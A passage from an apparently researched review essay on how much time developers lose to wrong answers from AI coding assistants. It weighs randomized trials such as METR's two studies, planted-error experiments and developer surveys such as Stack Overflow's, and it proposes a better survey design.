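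With AI-written code, a developer may have no colleague who remembers why a condition is there, even on the day the code is written. The developer can ask the assistant, but its explanation may also be wrong. Starr and Storey cite two lab studies of Copilot, with 24 and 20 participants, in which developers found it easier to get started with AI but harder to troubleshoot the resulting code. Their own interviews covered troubleshooting in general and relied on participants' memories, so they can't show how much harder AI-written code is to troubleshoot.

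The interviews suggest why recorded hours understate the cost. Developers said that an unsolved problem stays on their minds while they do other things, and that long confusion is tiring. They also distinguished the small puzzles that come up while writing code, which one developer put at hundreds a day, from faults that appear in a live system weeks later, which may involve logs, several servers and other people's code. A missed error in AI output usually becomes one of these later faults.

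Repair times vary so much that an average may be of little use. In another study that Starr and Storey cite, Alaboudi and LaToza watched videos of professional developers working on open-source projects. Of the 89 debugging episodes, the shortest took five seconds and the longest two hours.

### Fifteen minutes to get a project running

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that directly measure repair time in minutes. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini) and asked for complete projects that would run on a clean machine. Of the 300 projects, 205 ran as delivered. The other 95 (31.7%) did not fully run, though 14 of these lacked only an outside service such as a database. Manual debugging took about 15 minutes per failed project. The researchers calculate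 that this adds up to about eight hours per 100 projects, which is just under five minutes per project generated.

About 11% of Python projects failed, compared with 38% of JavaScript projects and 56% of Java projects. Missing packages, which the study set out to examine, accounted for only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs in the code itself, such as wrong file paths or variables without a starting value, caused another 50, and 16 projects were too malformed to process.

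The 15-minute average is the time spent on an obvious failure. The researchers ran the project, read the error message, installed a missing package or made the smallest useful fix, and ran it again. They stopped when the project ran or when they judged that they couldn't fix it, so the average doesn't always represent the time needed to reach working code. More importantly, a project counted as a success if it ran. A sales report program that ran but added up the wrong column would have been among the 205 successes, with no repair time recorded.

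Subtle errors are a large part of what this leaves out. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), functional bugs, in which code doesn't do what it should, are one of the two kinds that studies report most often. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who added AI code that appeared to work without checking it and found the errors only when the program ran. It concludes that finding an error this late takes much more effort than checking the code when accepting it, but it doesn't report how long either takes.

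If writing a project by hand would take three hours, an agent whose project always crashed at first but needed only 15 minutes of repair would still save the developer most of the work. Such an agent may well be more useful than one that declines the task, provided that the repaired project does what it should, which the study didn't test. Vangala and colleagues suggest that AI systems should test their own projects in a clean environment to catch such failures before a developer does.

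### Experiments with planted errors

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers planted a wrong answer in an assistant's output and timed the developer's whole response. The closest experiments measure either how developers repair an error or how they try to notice it.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an introductory C course where 917 students asked GPT-4o mini for code. Whenever the code passed hidden tests, the software tried to replace it with a version with a small bug, such as a loop that ran one step too far. The software left code that failed the tests unchanged, so students also saw the model's own errors.

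When the first code a student received had a planted bug, the next attempt to fix it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 51% when the error was the model's own. Students who edited the code changed a median of 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for one of the model's own. Pădurean and colleagues warn against concluding that planted bugs are inherently easier to fix, since the software added them only after the model had solved the problem. Still, nearly correct code took little work to repair once students knew it was wrong, and they knew because the tests failed and they had been told in the instructions to expect mistakes. The study therefore doesn't test how hard it is to notice an error, and it measures the effort of repair in edits and runs instead of minutes.

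*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested whether programmers could recognize incorrect assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true at that point. The 86 Python programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49% of the time, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations reduced the odds of an accurate judgment by 42% and made programmers more confident, much as the false comment about ties misled a participant in the live-programming study.

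The earlier example with missed errors assumed that the developer catches 80% of errors. If the developer caught only 49%, the break-even accuracy would rise from 55% to 69%. The real catch rate for patches may be higher than 49%, because an assertion is narrower than a patch and a developer can also run and test a patch. Few studies have measured this rate, even though it strongly affects the break-even accuracy.

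In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to measure how long 32 software practitioners spent reviewing Python files with planted faults. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer, although the pattern of their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. Checking time therefore depends partly on where developers think the code came from. The researchers did not score whether reviewers found the faults, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. Fourteen of the 32 used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check against or as background. Saved prompts may therefore provide some of the knowledge about intentions that developers lack when they debug other people's code.

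A study that times developers' responses to wrong code would also need a comparison group that receives correct code, because developers can lose time on correct code too. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), researchers designed a task to make GPT-3.5 fail, and one student was eventually told that the faulty code in the exercise had no errors. Another student received a correct solution but made a mistake when pasting it in, saw it fail and dismissed it. The student submitted the right answer nine minutes after first receiving it.

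## What do randomized trials show about time saved and lost?

Randomized trials can measure how AI changes the total time developers need for a piece of work. Some trials use the developers' own work, where errors occur at their natural rate. In lab studies of how wrong answers can mislead developers, by contrast, researchers choose the tasks and sometimes plant the errors. The trial results range from large time savings to a clear loss, partly because the trials measured different things.

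### The early trials

In the best-known early trial, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, according to *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025). Michels and colleagues note that this single two-hour exercise produced the most repeated productivity figure in the literature they reviewed. Paradis and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google developers on a C++ task and found a 21% speedup, but it wasn't statistically significant once they controlled for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

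Cui and colleagues measured output instead of time. In their experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only measure of quality was how often the code built successfully, which is a weak check because code that builds can still be wrong. That rate fell at Accenture but showed no difference across the three companies combined.

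Counting output has another weakness. Developers who split the same work into more pull requests look more productive, even if nothing else has changed.

### METR's first trial

METR's first trial avoided that problem by having developers define each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were old and large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

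Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, usually split into tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work to the project for its usual review and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for.

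The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly bigger, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. To correct for the difference, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

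log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is random variation. The effect of AI is e^β − 1, which came to 0.19. Self-reported times don't seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own reports.

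Lijo reanalysed the public data and found that a different definition of the average effect gives 24%. He also calculated that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it, so the data don't show how long it would have taken the other way. AI may have slowed down nearly every task a little, or it may have saved time on most of them and lost a great deal on the rest. Wrong answers that waste a lot of time would produce the second pattern, but the trial can't show which pattern occurred.

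### The gap between perceived and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took, and AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. They had some sense of where AI would be more useful, but overestimated how useful it would be overall.

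Developers could always choose not to use AI, but Becker and colleagues think overoptimism kept them using it even though it slowed them down. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Someone may reasonably prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and a half, so continued use doesn't prove that they misjudged the time. But the 20% estimate, which was specifically about time, was wrong by a wide margin.

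Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism, unreliable AI output, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. One developer said the AI didn't know that a particular line was needed for an odd case of backwards compatibility. An assistant that deletes such a line has given a confidently wrong answer, and only someone who knows the project's history is likely to notice.

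The evidence for each explanation is weak by itself, because 246 tasks are too few to split into many subgroups. For example, only one developer reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. Including that developer reduced the estimated speedup for the experienced group to about zero.

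### How much of the slowdown came from bad output?

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, according to usage data for 13 of the 16. They may have rejected some correct suggestions because they preferred another approach. But all the developers said they had to modify AI code, 56% said they often had to make major changes, and 75% said they read every line.

Some developers described the kind of loss the cost model includes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted everything and wrote the code by hand. Another had to find and remove odd changes the AI had made in unrelated parts of the code.

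To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues had people label screen recordings in steps of about 10 seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it.

If all of that reviewing and cleaning disappeared and nothing else changed, more than half of the slowdown would be gone, but developers would still be about 8% slower than without AI. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, and removing 9% of that time leaves about 108 minutes (119 × 0.91). Reviewing and cleaning would have to take up 16% of the time for its removal to eliminate the slowdown. This calculation is rough because the size of the slowdown is so uncertain. At the low end of the interval,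 where AI slows developers by 2%, removing the same 9% would make them faster than without AI (1.02 × 0.91 ≈ 0.93).

The 9% also doesn't measure time lost to wrong answers, because it includes time spent reading correct code, which developers would have to do even if the AI never made a mistake. It includes style changes too. These projects had strict standards, and developers complained about code conventions as well as errors, so they spent some of the clean-up time on code that already worked.

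The figure is too low in other ways. The labellers had separate categories for writing a prompt, waiting for AI output, reading it and cleaning it up, but the cleanup category covered small jobs such as fixing spacing and minor restructuring. Running tests, checking results by hand and using a debugger each had a single category, whether a person or an AI had written the code. If a developer spent 40 minutes in a debugger because of a wrong AI patch, those minutes probably counted as ordinary debugging. Time spent writing a second prompt because the first answer was wrong counted as prompting.

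The recordings were also a selective sample. After discarding those with technical problems, cheating or large discrepancies in time, the researchers had 74 recordings covering 84 hours, 44 of them from tasks where AI was allowed. The labellers started with the shorter recordings so that they could finish more of them. If long false leads make recordings longer, the sample contains too few such leads. Developers often didn't record small changes they made after a review. In about one in six of the recordings where AI was allowed, the developer didn't use an AI model, except perhaps for autocomplete.

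Some errors may have reached the reviewer. After the first review, developers spent an average of 15 more minutes on tasks with AI allowed and 9 on the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial didn't count the reviewer's time or any time spent on errors found after the project merged the code. Becker and colleagues say mistakes are rare in code these projects merge, which would make such errors less of a problem here than in projects with lighter review.

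### METR's second trial

The tools changed quickly after that. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes the earlier productivity studies as covering completion and chat tools, although developers in METR's first trial used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which many developers used newer agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

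| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial are savings, but both intervals include zero. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The first paper had suggested that AI would help more in such projects, yet their estimated saving is the smaller of the two. The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

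METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial is missing some of the people who expect the most from AI. METR's survey found that those who did take part often held tasks back. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand, because random assignment might forbid using AI.

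A few such omissions can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, and nine others that take two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer leaves the big task out of the trial, the results will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved.

METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

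Measuring time also became harder. A developer who works on something else while an agent runs may not know how many minutes to report for each task. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had used AI. Two tasks that take the same time may therefore not produce equivalent work.

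TFD (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer who gained most. These differences support METR's concern, because the developers were holding back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

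If developers keep the tasks that AI does well out of this trial, AI probably gives more wrong answers on the remaining tasks than it does in their ordinary work. An error rate measured in the trial would then be too high, even if the researchers had checked every answer.

We also can't tell from the change from +19% to −18% among returning developers whether wrong answers wasted less time. The newer tools may have made fewer mistakes, but they may also have done more of the work while the developer was busy elsewhere. The developers also had more practice and were choosing different tasks.

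### What the next developer inherits

Both METR trials measured the time of the developer who did the task. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues asked whether AI-assisted code causes extra work for the next developer who changes it. They ran the experiment in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly before coding agents became common. Nearly all of the 151 people who completed it were professional developers.

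In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java web application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second, 75 other people each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature to it without AI.

People who used AI in the first phase had a 30.7% shorter median time than those who didn't. This comparison wasn't randomized, because Borg and colleagues gave AI to people who already preferred working with it, so that fewer participants would break the rules. The two groups may have differed in other ways that affected their speed.

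In the second phase, which was randomized, the median time to extend the code was 136 minutes if the first developer had used AI and 173 minutes if not. Extending the AI-assisted code was therefore 37 minutes faster, but the interval for that difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower.

Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the effect. They estimated that code by habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with a range from 45% less to 33% more. The probability that such code was quicker to extend was 76% with a neutral starting assumption but below 40% with a pessimistic one, so the data don't settle the question.

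One problem was that the second phase had too few participants. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, which made their automatic timings useless, so the researchers asked for estimates to the nearest half hour.

The results are evidence against a very large delay for the next developer, but not against a moderate one. A 38-minute delay would be 22% of the median time for code written without AI. If both features took equally long to write by hand, one such delay would cancel about 70% of the 30.7% saved in the first phase. Most code that stays in use changes more than once, so the total delay could be longer. The data are equally compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer a good deal of time.

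Borg and colleagues' measure of downstream effects leaves out the most obvious errors, because they excluded any solution that failed the acceptance tests and nobody in the second phase had to repair one. Their comparison of first-phase times also leaves out the time spent by people who never submitted a valid solution, who numbered 20 among those assigned to work with AI and 23 among those assigned to work without it. Some of those 20 may have lost hours to wrong AI answers.

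Participants described a few false leads in their comments. One said Copilot pointed them to the wrong problem during debugging. A student found the AI good at writing new features but terrible at fixing bugs. It missed that the program was adding newly retrieved data to the old data instead of replacing it, which took the student some time to work out. Both participants were in the group with the shorter median time.

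### Understanding one's own code

Developers in the second phase of *Echoes of AI* extended code they hadn't written, so the experiment couldn't show whether AI leaves developers knowing less about their own code, which would make later errors harder to catch and trace. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) tested this directly in a trial of 54 computer science students, who built a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Each student was randomly given either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1, and there was no group without AI.

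The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, a large gap by the usual conventions, on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what a particular piece was for. Students who pasted in their prompts or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less.

All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own program, with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but they had also started with more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the tool affected how accurate the first version was, so students who reached the same accuracy with different tools may have differed in ability.

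Balepur and colleagues didn't measure how well students found or repaired errors. But the interviews on troubleshooting suggest that developers can't fix a fault until they understand what the program is doing. If an agent saves 20 minutes on a task but its user understands the result poorly, the user may lose part of that saving the first time something breaks. A trial that stops timing when the task is finished would record the 20 minutes saved but miss any time lost later.

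### Why total time can't isolate the cost of wrong answers

As the earlier ten-task example showed, total time can be the same with two assistants even if only one of them loses time to wrong answers. Likewise, a slowdown in a trial doesn't by itself show that time was lost to wrong answers.

The table shows three hypothetical assistants for a task that takes 100 minutes by hand. Each causes the 19% slowdown METR measured. Whenever an assistant is wrong, the developer catches the error and then does the task by hand. The last column compares each assistant with one that gives the same correct answers but immediately declines whenever it would have been wrong.

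| How often the assistant is right | Prompting, waiting, checking and finishing | Undoing a wrong answer | Average total | Time lost to wrong answers, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 119 min | none | 119 min | 0 min |
| Half the time | 49 min | 40 min | 119 min | 44.5 min |
| Never | 19 min | 0 min | 119 min | 19 min |

The assistant that is always right is slow to use, but its users lose no time to errors. Users of the assistant that is right half the time lose more than twice as much time to errors as the net slowdown, but the time saved by its correct answers offsets much of that loss. If it declined to answer whenever it would have been wrong, the average task would take 74.5 minutes, and the same trial would show a 25% time saving.

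These trials compared AI with no AI, or one kind of AI with another. None tested an assistant that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, so the trials can help a company decide whether to buy a tool but not whether the tool should answer less often. Activity labels like METR's come closer to showing that, especially if researchers follow each answer from the prompt until the developer keeps or discards it. Even then, someone has to judge whether the AI caused a given debugging session.

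Missed errors can also look like time saved when only time is measured, as in the live-programming study. Lijo points to an experiment in which management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were faster but more often wrong.

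## What do developers report, and how far can their reports be trusted?

The most widely quoted survey figures on wrong AI answers come from the *Developer Survey 2025* by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In it, 66% of respondents named "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming.

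### What the 66% means

The survey received over 49,000 responses, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), but only 31,476 people answered the question "When using AI tools, which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" They could tick as many answers as they liked, and only 4% said they hadn't encountered any problems.

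The 66% is a share of everyone who answered the question, including the 23.5% who ticked "I don't use AI tools regularly". Among regular users, the share would be 86% if none of that 23.5% also ticked "almost right", and 56% if all of them did. The published totals don't show where in that range the true figure lies.

Other accounts misstate what the survey's figures measure, including one by Stack Overflow itself. Its blog post announcing the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), says 45% are frustrated by almost-right answers and 66% spend more time fixing them. VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025) reports the 66% correctly but says 45% find that debugging AI code takes "more time than expected", although the survey didn't ask about expectations. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports both figures correctly.

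The original wording, that debugging AI code takes more time, could mean more time than debugging one's own code, debugging a colleague's code or doing the whole task by hand. Suppose a function takes 40 minutes to write by hand and 10 to debug, while with AI it takes 5 minutes to request and 25 to debug. Debugging takes two and a half times as long, so the developer can truthfully tick the box, even though the function is finished 20 minutes sooner.

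Other answers in the same survey suggest that many developers are in this position. Of 12,823 people who rated the effects of AI agents on their work, 70% agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific tasks. Only 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code, and 30% disagreed.

### Did trust really triple in a year?

The 2025 survey answers describe older habits. At that time, 14% of respondents used AI agents at work every day. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports 37% in a smaller survey from April 2026.

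Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses, reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the answer options changed from degrees of trust and distrust to descriptions of situations. The most popular option in 2026, chosen by 48% of 14,304 people, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could choose that answer in 2026 without having changed their mind.

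Responses barely changed on a question whose wording changed less. The share of developers with a favourable view of using AI in their work was 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026, while the unfavourable share was 20% and then 22%. Most of the apparent jump in trust is therefore probably due to the new answer options. The 2025 trust figure is also uncertain, since Stack Overflow has given it as 33%, 31% and 29% in different places.

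The 48% is still informative because it concerns checking time. In the cost model, quick checks lower the break-even accuracy, so developers who trust AI only where checking is easy are roughly following that model. But the survey doesn't show how long their checks take or how often they miss an error.

Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that about 73% of respondents rated AI useful or very useful for debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). This is consistent with the 45% from the year before, because that question was about finding bugs in code that AI wrote, not about using AI to find bugs.

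Neither year's respondents are a random sample of developers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. AI may have made this problem worse, because people whose AI answers are usually right have less reason to visit the site and so are less likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visit the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visit more to check the source of AI answers.

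### The same developers, six months apart

Stack Overflow surveys a different group of people each year, so its results can't show how an individual developer's experience changes. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional developers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, and 95 people took part in both. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

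Participants said whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using AI: designing, writing, refactoring, reviewing, testing and debugging. In both rounds, 69% reported spending less time on the six tasks overall. By the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and 2% reported spending more.

On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "about the same", reviewing was the only task with an average rating above 3, at 3.15 in the second round. Debugging averaged 2.84 among people who answered both times, and did not change. None of the six ratings changed significantly between rounds, but when Vella and Blincoe grouped the tasks, they found a significant shift in balance from creating code towards verifying it.

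The researchers had expected more people to report spending extra time on testing and review. One explanation they offer is that developers don't think of judging a suggestion, or scanning it for mistakes, as "testing" or "code review". The questionnaire also had no entry for writing prompts or steering the assistant. Some of the time saved on the six tasks may have gone into work the questionnaire didn't cover, so the 69% can't be read as the share of developers who finished their work sooner.

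In written answers, one participant reported checking AI output less than before and another reported checking it more. The first recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. The second now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure, or a hallucination. Both could be responding sensibly to their own tools and tasks, in which case an average change in checking would describe neither.

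Participants also described time lost to wrong answers. One got stuck in a loop of prompts. Another went back to the documentation after the assistant referred to methods that no longer existed in their version. But a third said that a "wrong-but-close answer" can show what to search for next. A survey that counts every wrong answer as a loss would misclassify answers that help in this way.

In both rounds, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. The study included only people who were using AI assistants at the time, so it left out anyone who had stopped because of bad answers. Vella and Blincoe say the figure should be read as 84% of continuing users, and they warn that disillusioned users may have been less likely to return for the second round.

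### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The rest included researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers. METR asked them how much more valuable their work was with AI and how much faster they did it.

The distinction matters because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9 times. But nobody would have spent three weeks on that website, and it may be worth very little.

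The cost model assumes that when an assistant declines, the developer does the task by hand. If the task is only worth doing with AI, the developer drops it instead and loses almost no time. If the assistant gives a wrong answer on such a task and the developer spends an hour repairing it, declining would have saved the whole hour.

METR measured value with three questions. One asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent working without AI an employer would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value, compared with a median of 3 times for speed. In answer to one of the value questions, respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

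METR gives several reasons to doubt these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views or habits. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. The answers to two of the value questions also should have matched but didn't.

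METR then looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It examined public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others' claims because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

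METR asked people how they divided their working time between activities, and its data checks flagged answers in which even the lowest estimates added up to 150% or more. This was by far the most common fault the checks found. If people struggle to divide up their whole working week, they will probably also struggle to say what share of it they spend repairing AI errors.

Like the trials, the survey's main questions measure only a net effect, so the answers don't show how much time people lost to errors.

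### Company surveys and what their sponsors sell

Many surveys of developers come from companies with products to sell. The sponsor chooses the question, the answer options and which result goes in the headline. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers one such survey by Atlassian, which sells Jira.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Question | Result | What the sponsor sells |
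|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 31,476 | Problems or frustrations encountered with AI tools | 66% ticked "almost right" and 45.2% ticked longer debugging | Knowledge systems for companies, technical data for AI developers, advertising |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 12,823 | Agreement that agents reduced time on specific tasks | 70% agreed | As above |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,304 | How much they trust AI output in their workflow | 48% trust it when they can easily verify it | As above |
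| Atlassian, 2026 | Developers and engineering leaders | Time saved each week with AI | 26% of developers saved ten hours or more, down from 68% in 2025 | Software for planning and tracking work |

Stack Overflow advertises its data as verified knowledge that makes AI more trustworthy, so it benefits commercially if developers are uneasy about AI answers. Its numbers may still be right, and it also publishes results favourable to AI, but its summaries need checking against the survey responses. For example, the 2026 survey reports that 93% of respondents think verifying an AI answer "all comes down to citing your sources", but that figure includes 14% who rated sources only "somewhat important". A cited source also doesn't show that code works.

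Atlassian's 42-point drop may reflect developers losing more time to errors or becoming more realistic about what they save. A developer whose estimate fell from ten hours to nine would also have left the top group. Atlassian's respondents reported that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. If that is right, surveys that question only developers miss much of the correction work. But the figure combines managing with correcting, and managing takes time even when the output is right.

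Surveys provide even less information about errors that reach a live system. In 2026, 20% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, compared with 61% who used it for debugging. In 2025, Stack Overflow reported that 76% had no plans to use AI for deployment and monitoring, but that figure counted only respondents who had ruled out AI for at least one task. The share is about 65% when calculated from the published counts for all answers about deployment and monitoring.

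Both figures cover only where developers use AI, and its mistakes can cause failures elsewhere. A developer who never uses an agent on a production server can still merge a faulty line of AI-written code that brings the server down.

### Why these answers can't be turned into hours

Asking whether someone has ever encountered a problem reveals little about how often it happens. If an assistant is wrong on a share q of tasks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n tasks is

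1 − (1 − q)^n

An assistant that is wrong once in 200 tasks will give 99.3% of its users at least one wrong answer over 1,000 tasks, perhaps a year's use. If it is wrong once in five tasks, practically all of them will get one. The two assistants would look almost the same in a survey, although one makes 40 times as many mistakes. In practice, fewer people tick the box, probably because they report what bothers them rather than everything that has happened, so the 66% reflects annoyance as well as experience.

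Even a question about frequency would leave out duration, which can be anything from a few seconds to an afternoon.

Asking developers whether debugging took "longer than expected" would give a poor baseline, because expectations change with the tool. A developer who expects AI to finish an hour's work in ten minutes will be disappointed if it takes thirty. As models improve, developers may expect more of them and report just as much frustration while losing less time.

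Developers' answers can overstate or understate the problem. Vella and Blincoe note that developers may give too much weight to memorable events when summarising months of use. An afternoon spent on a false lead is easier to remember than forty correct functions, so errors may seem more common than they are. But developers can't report errors they never noticed, and a developer who has moved to another project may not hear that a colleague spent two days repairing their code.

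Stack Overflow's list of frustrations had no option for an assistant that declined a task it could have done, or that asked too many questions before starting, so developers could mention these problems only under "Other". For comparing a wrong answer with no answer, refusals are the list's most important omission. A company that used the results to redesign its assistant would see many complaints about wrong answers and almost none about refusals, and might make the assistant too cautious.

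### A better question

A more useful survey would ask about one recent task instead of months of work. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from Google's research programme on software delivery, already narrows some questions to the main application or service a person works on. A survey on wrong answers could narrow them further:

> These questions are about the last task you finished or gave up on for which you asked an AI tool for code or a diagnosis, even if nothing interesting happened. (1) Was the AI's first answer correct, partly usable or wrong, did it decline to answer, or do you not know yet? (2) How many minutes did you spend checking that answer? (3) If any of it was wrong, how many more minutes did you and others spend following, undoing or repairing it? (4) How long would the task have taken you without AI, and would you have done it at all? (5) If the AI had immediately said that it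 couldn't do the task, would you have finished sooner or later than you did, and by how many minutes?

Asking developers about their most recent task stops them from choosing the most memorable one. The task should also be finished, because asking about current work would sample long tasks more often than short ones. Respondents would also need to report how many such tasks they did that week, so that researchers can give more weight to people who use AI more.

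In the fifth question, respondents compare the wrong answer with a refusal, and they can say that the wrong answer helped. Suppose 1,000 people reply, and 130 of them received a wrong answer that they caught. If those 130 would have finished an average of 30 minutes sooner after a refusal, wrong answers added an average of 3.9 minutes per task across the whole sample.

Researchers would then have to ask again a month or two later whether anyone had found an error in the work. If 20 answers that had seemed correct turned out to be wrong, and each took 180 minutes more than a refusal would have, the average extra time would rise to 7.5 minutes per task. One outage that took five people a full week would add another 12 minutes per task. The survey should therefore report the average with and without its largest cases. A median would not reflect those cases, since most people would have lost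 no time.

Surveys should randomly sample a company's developers, including those who have stopped using AI, rather than rely on people who followed a link. Reviewers and on-call engineers should get a separate version that starts with the last fault they repaired, because the person who accepted the code may never learn what happened to it.

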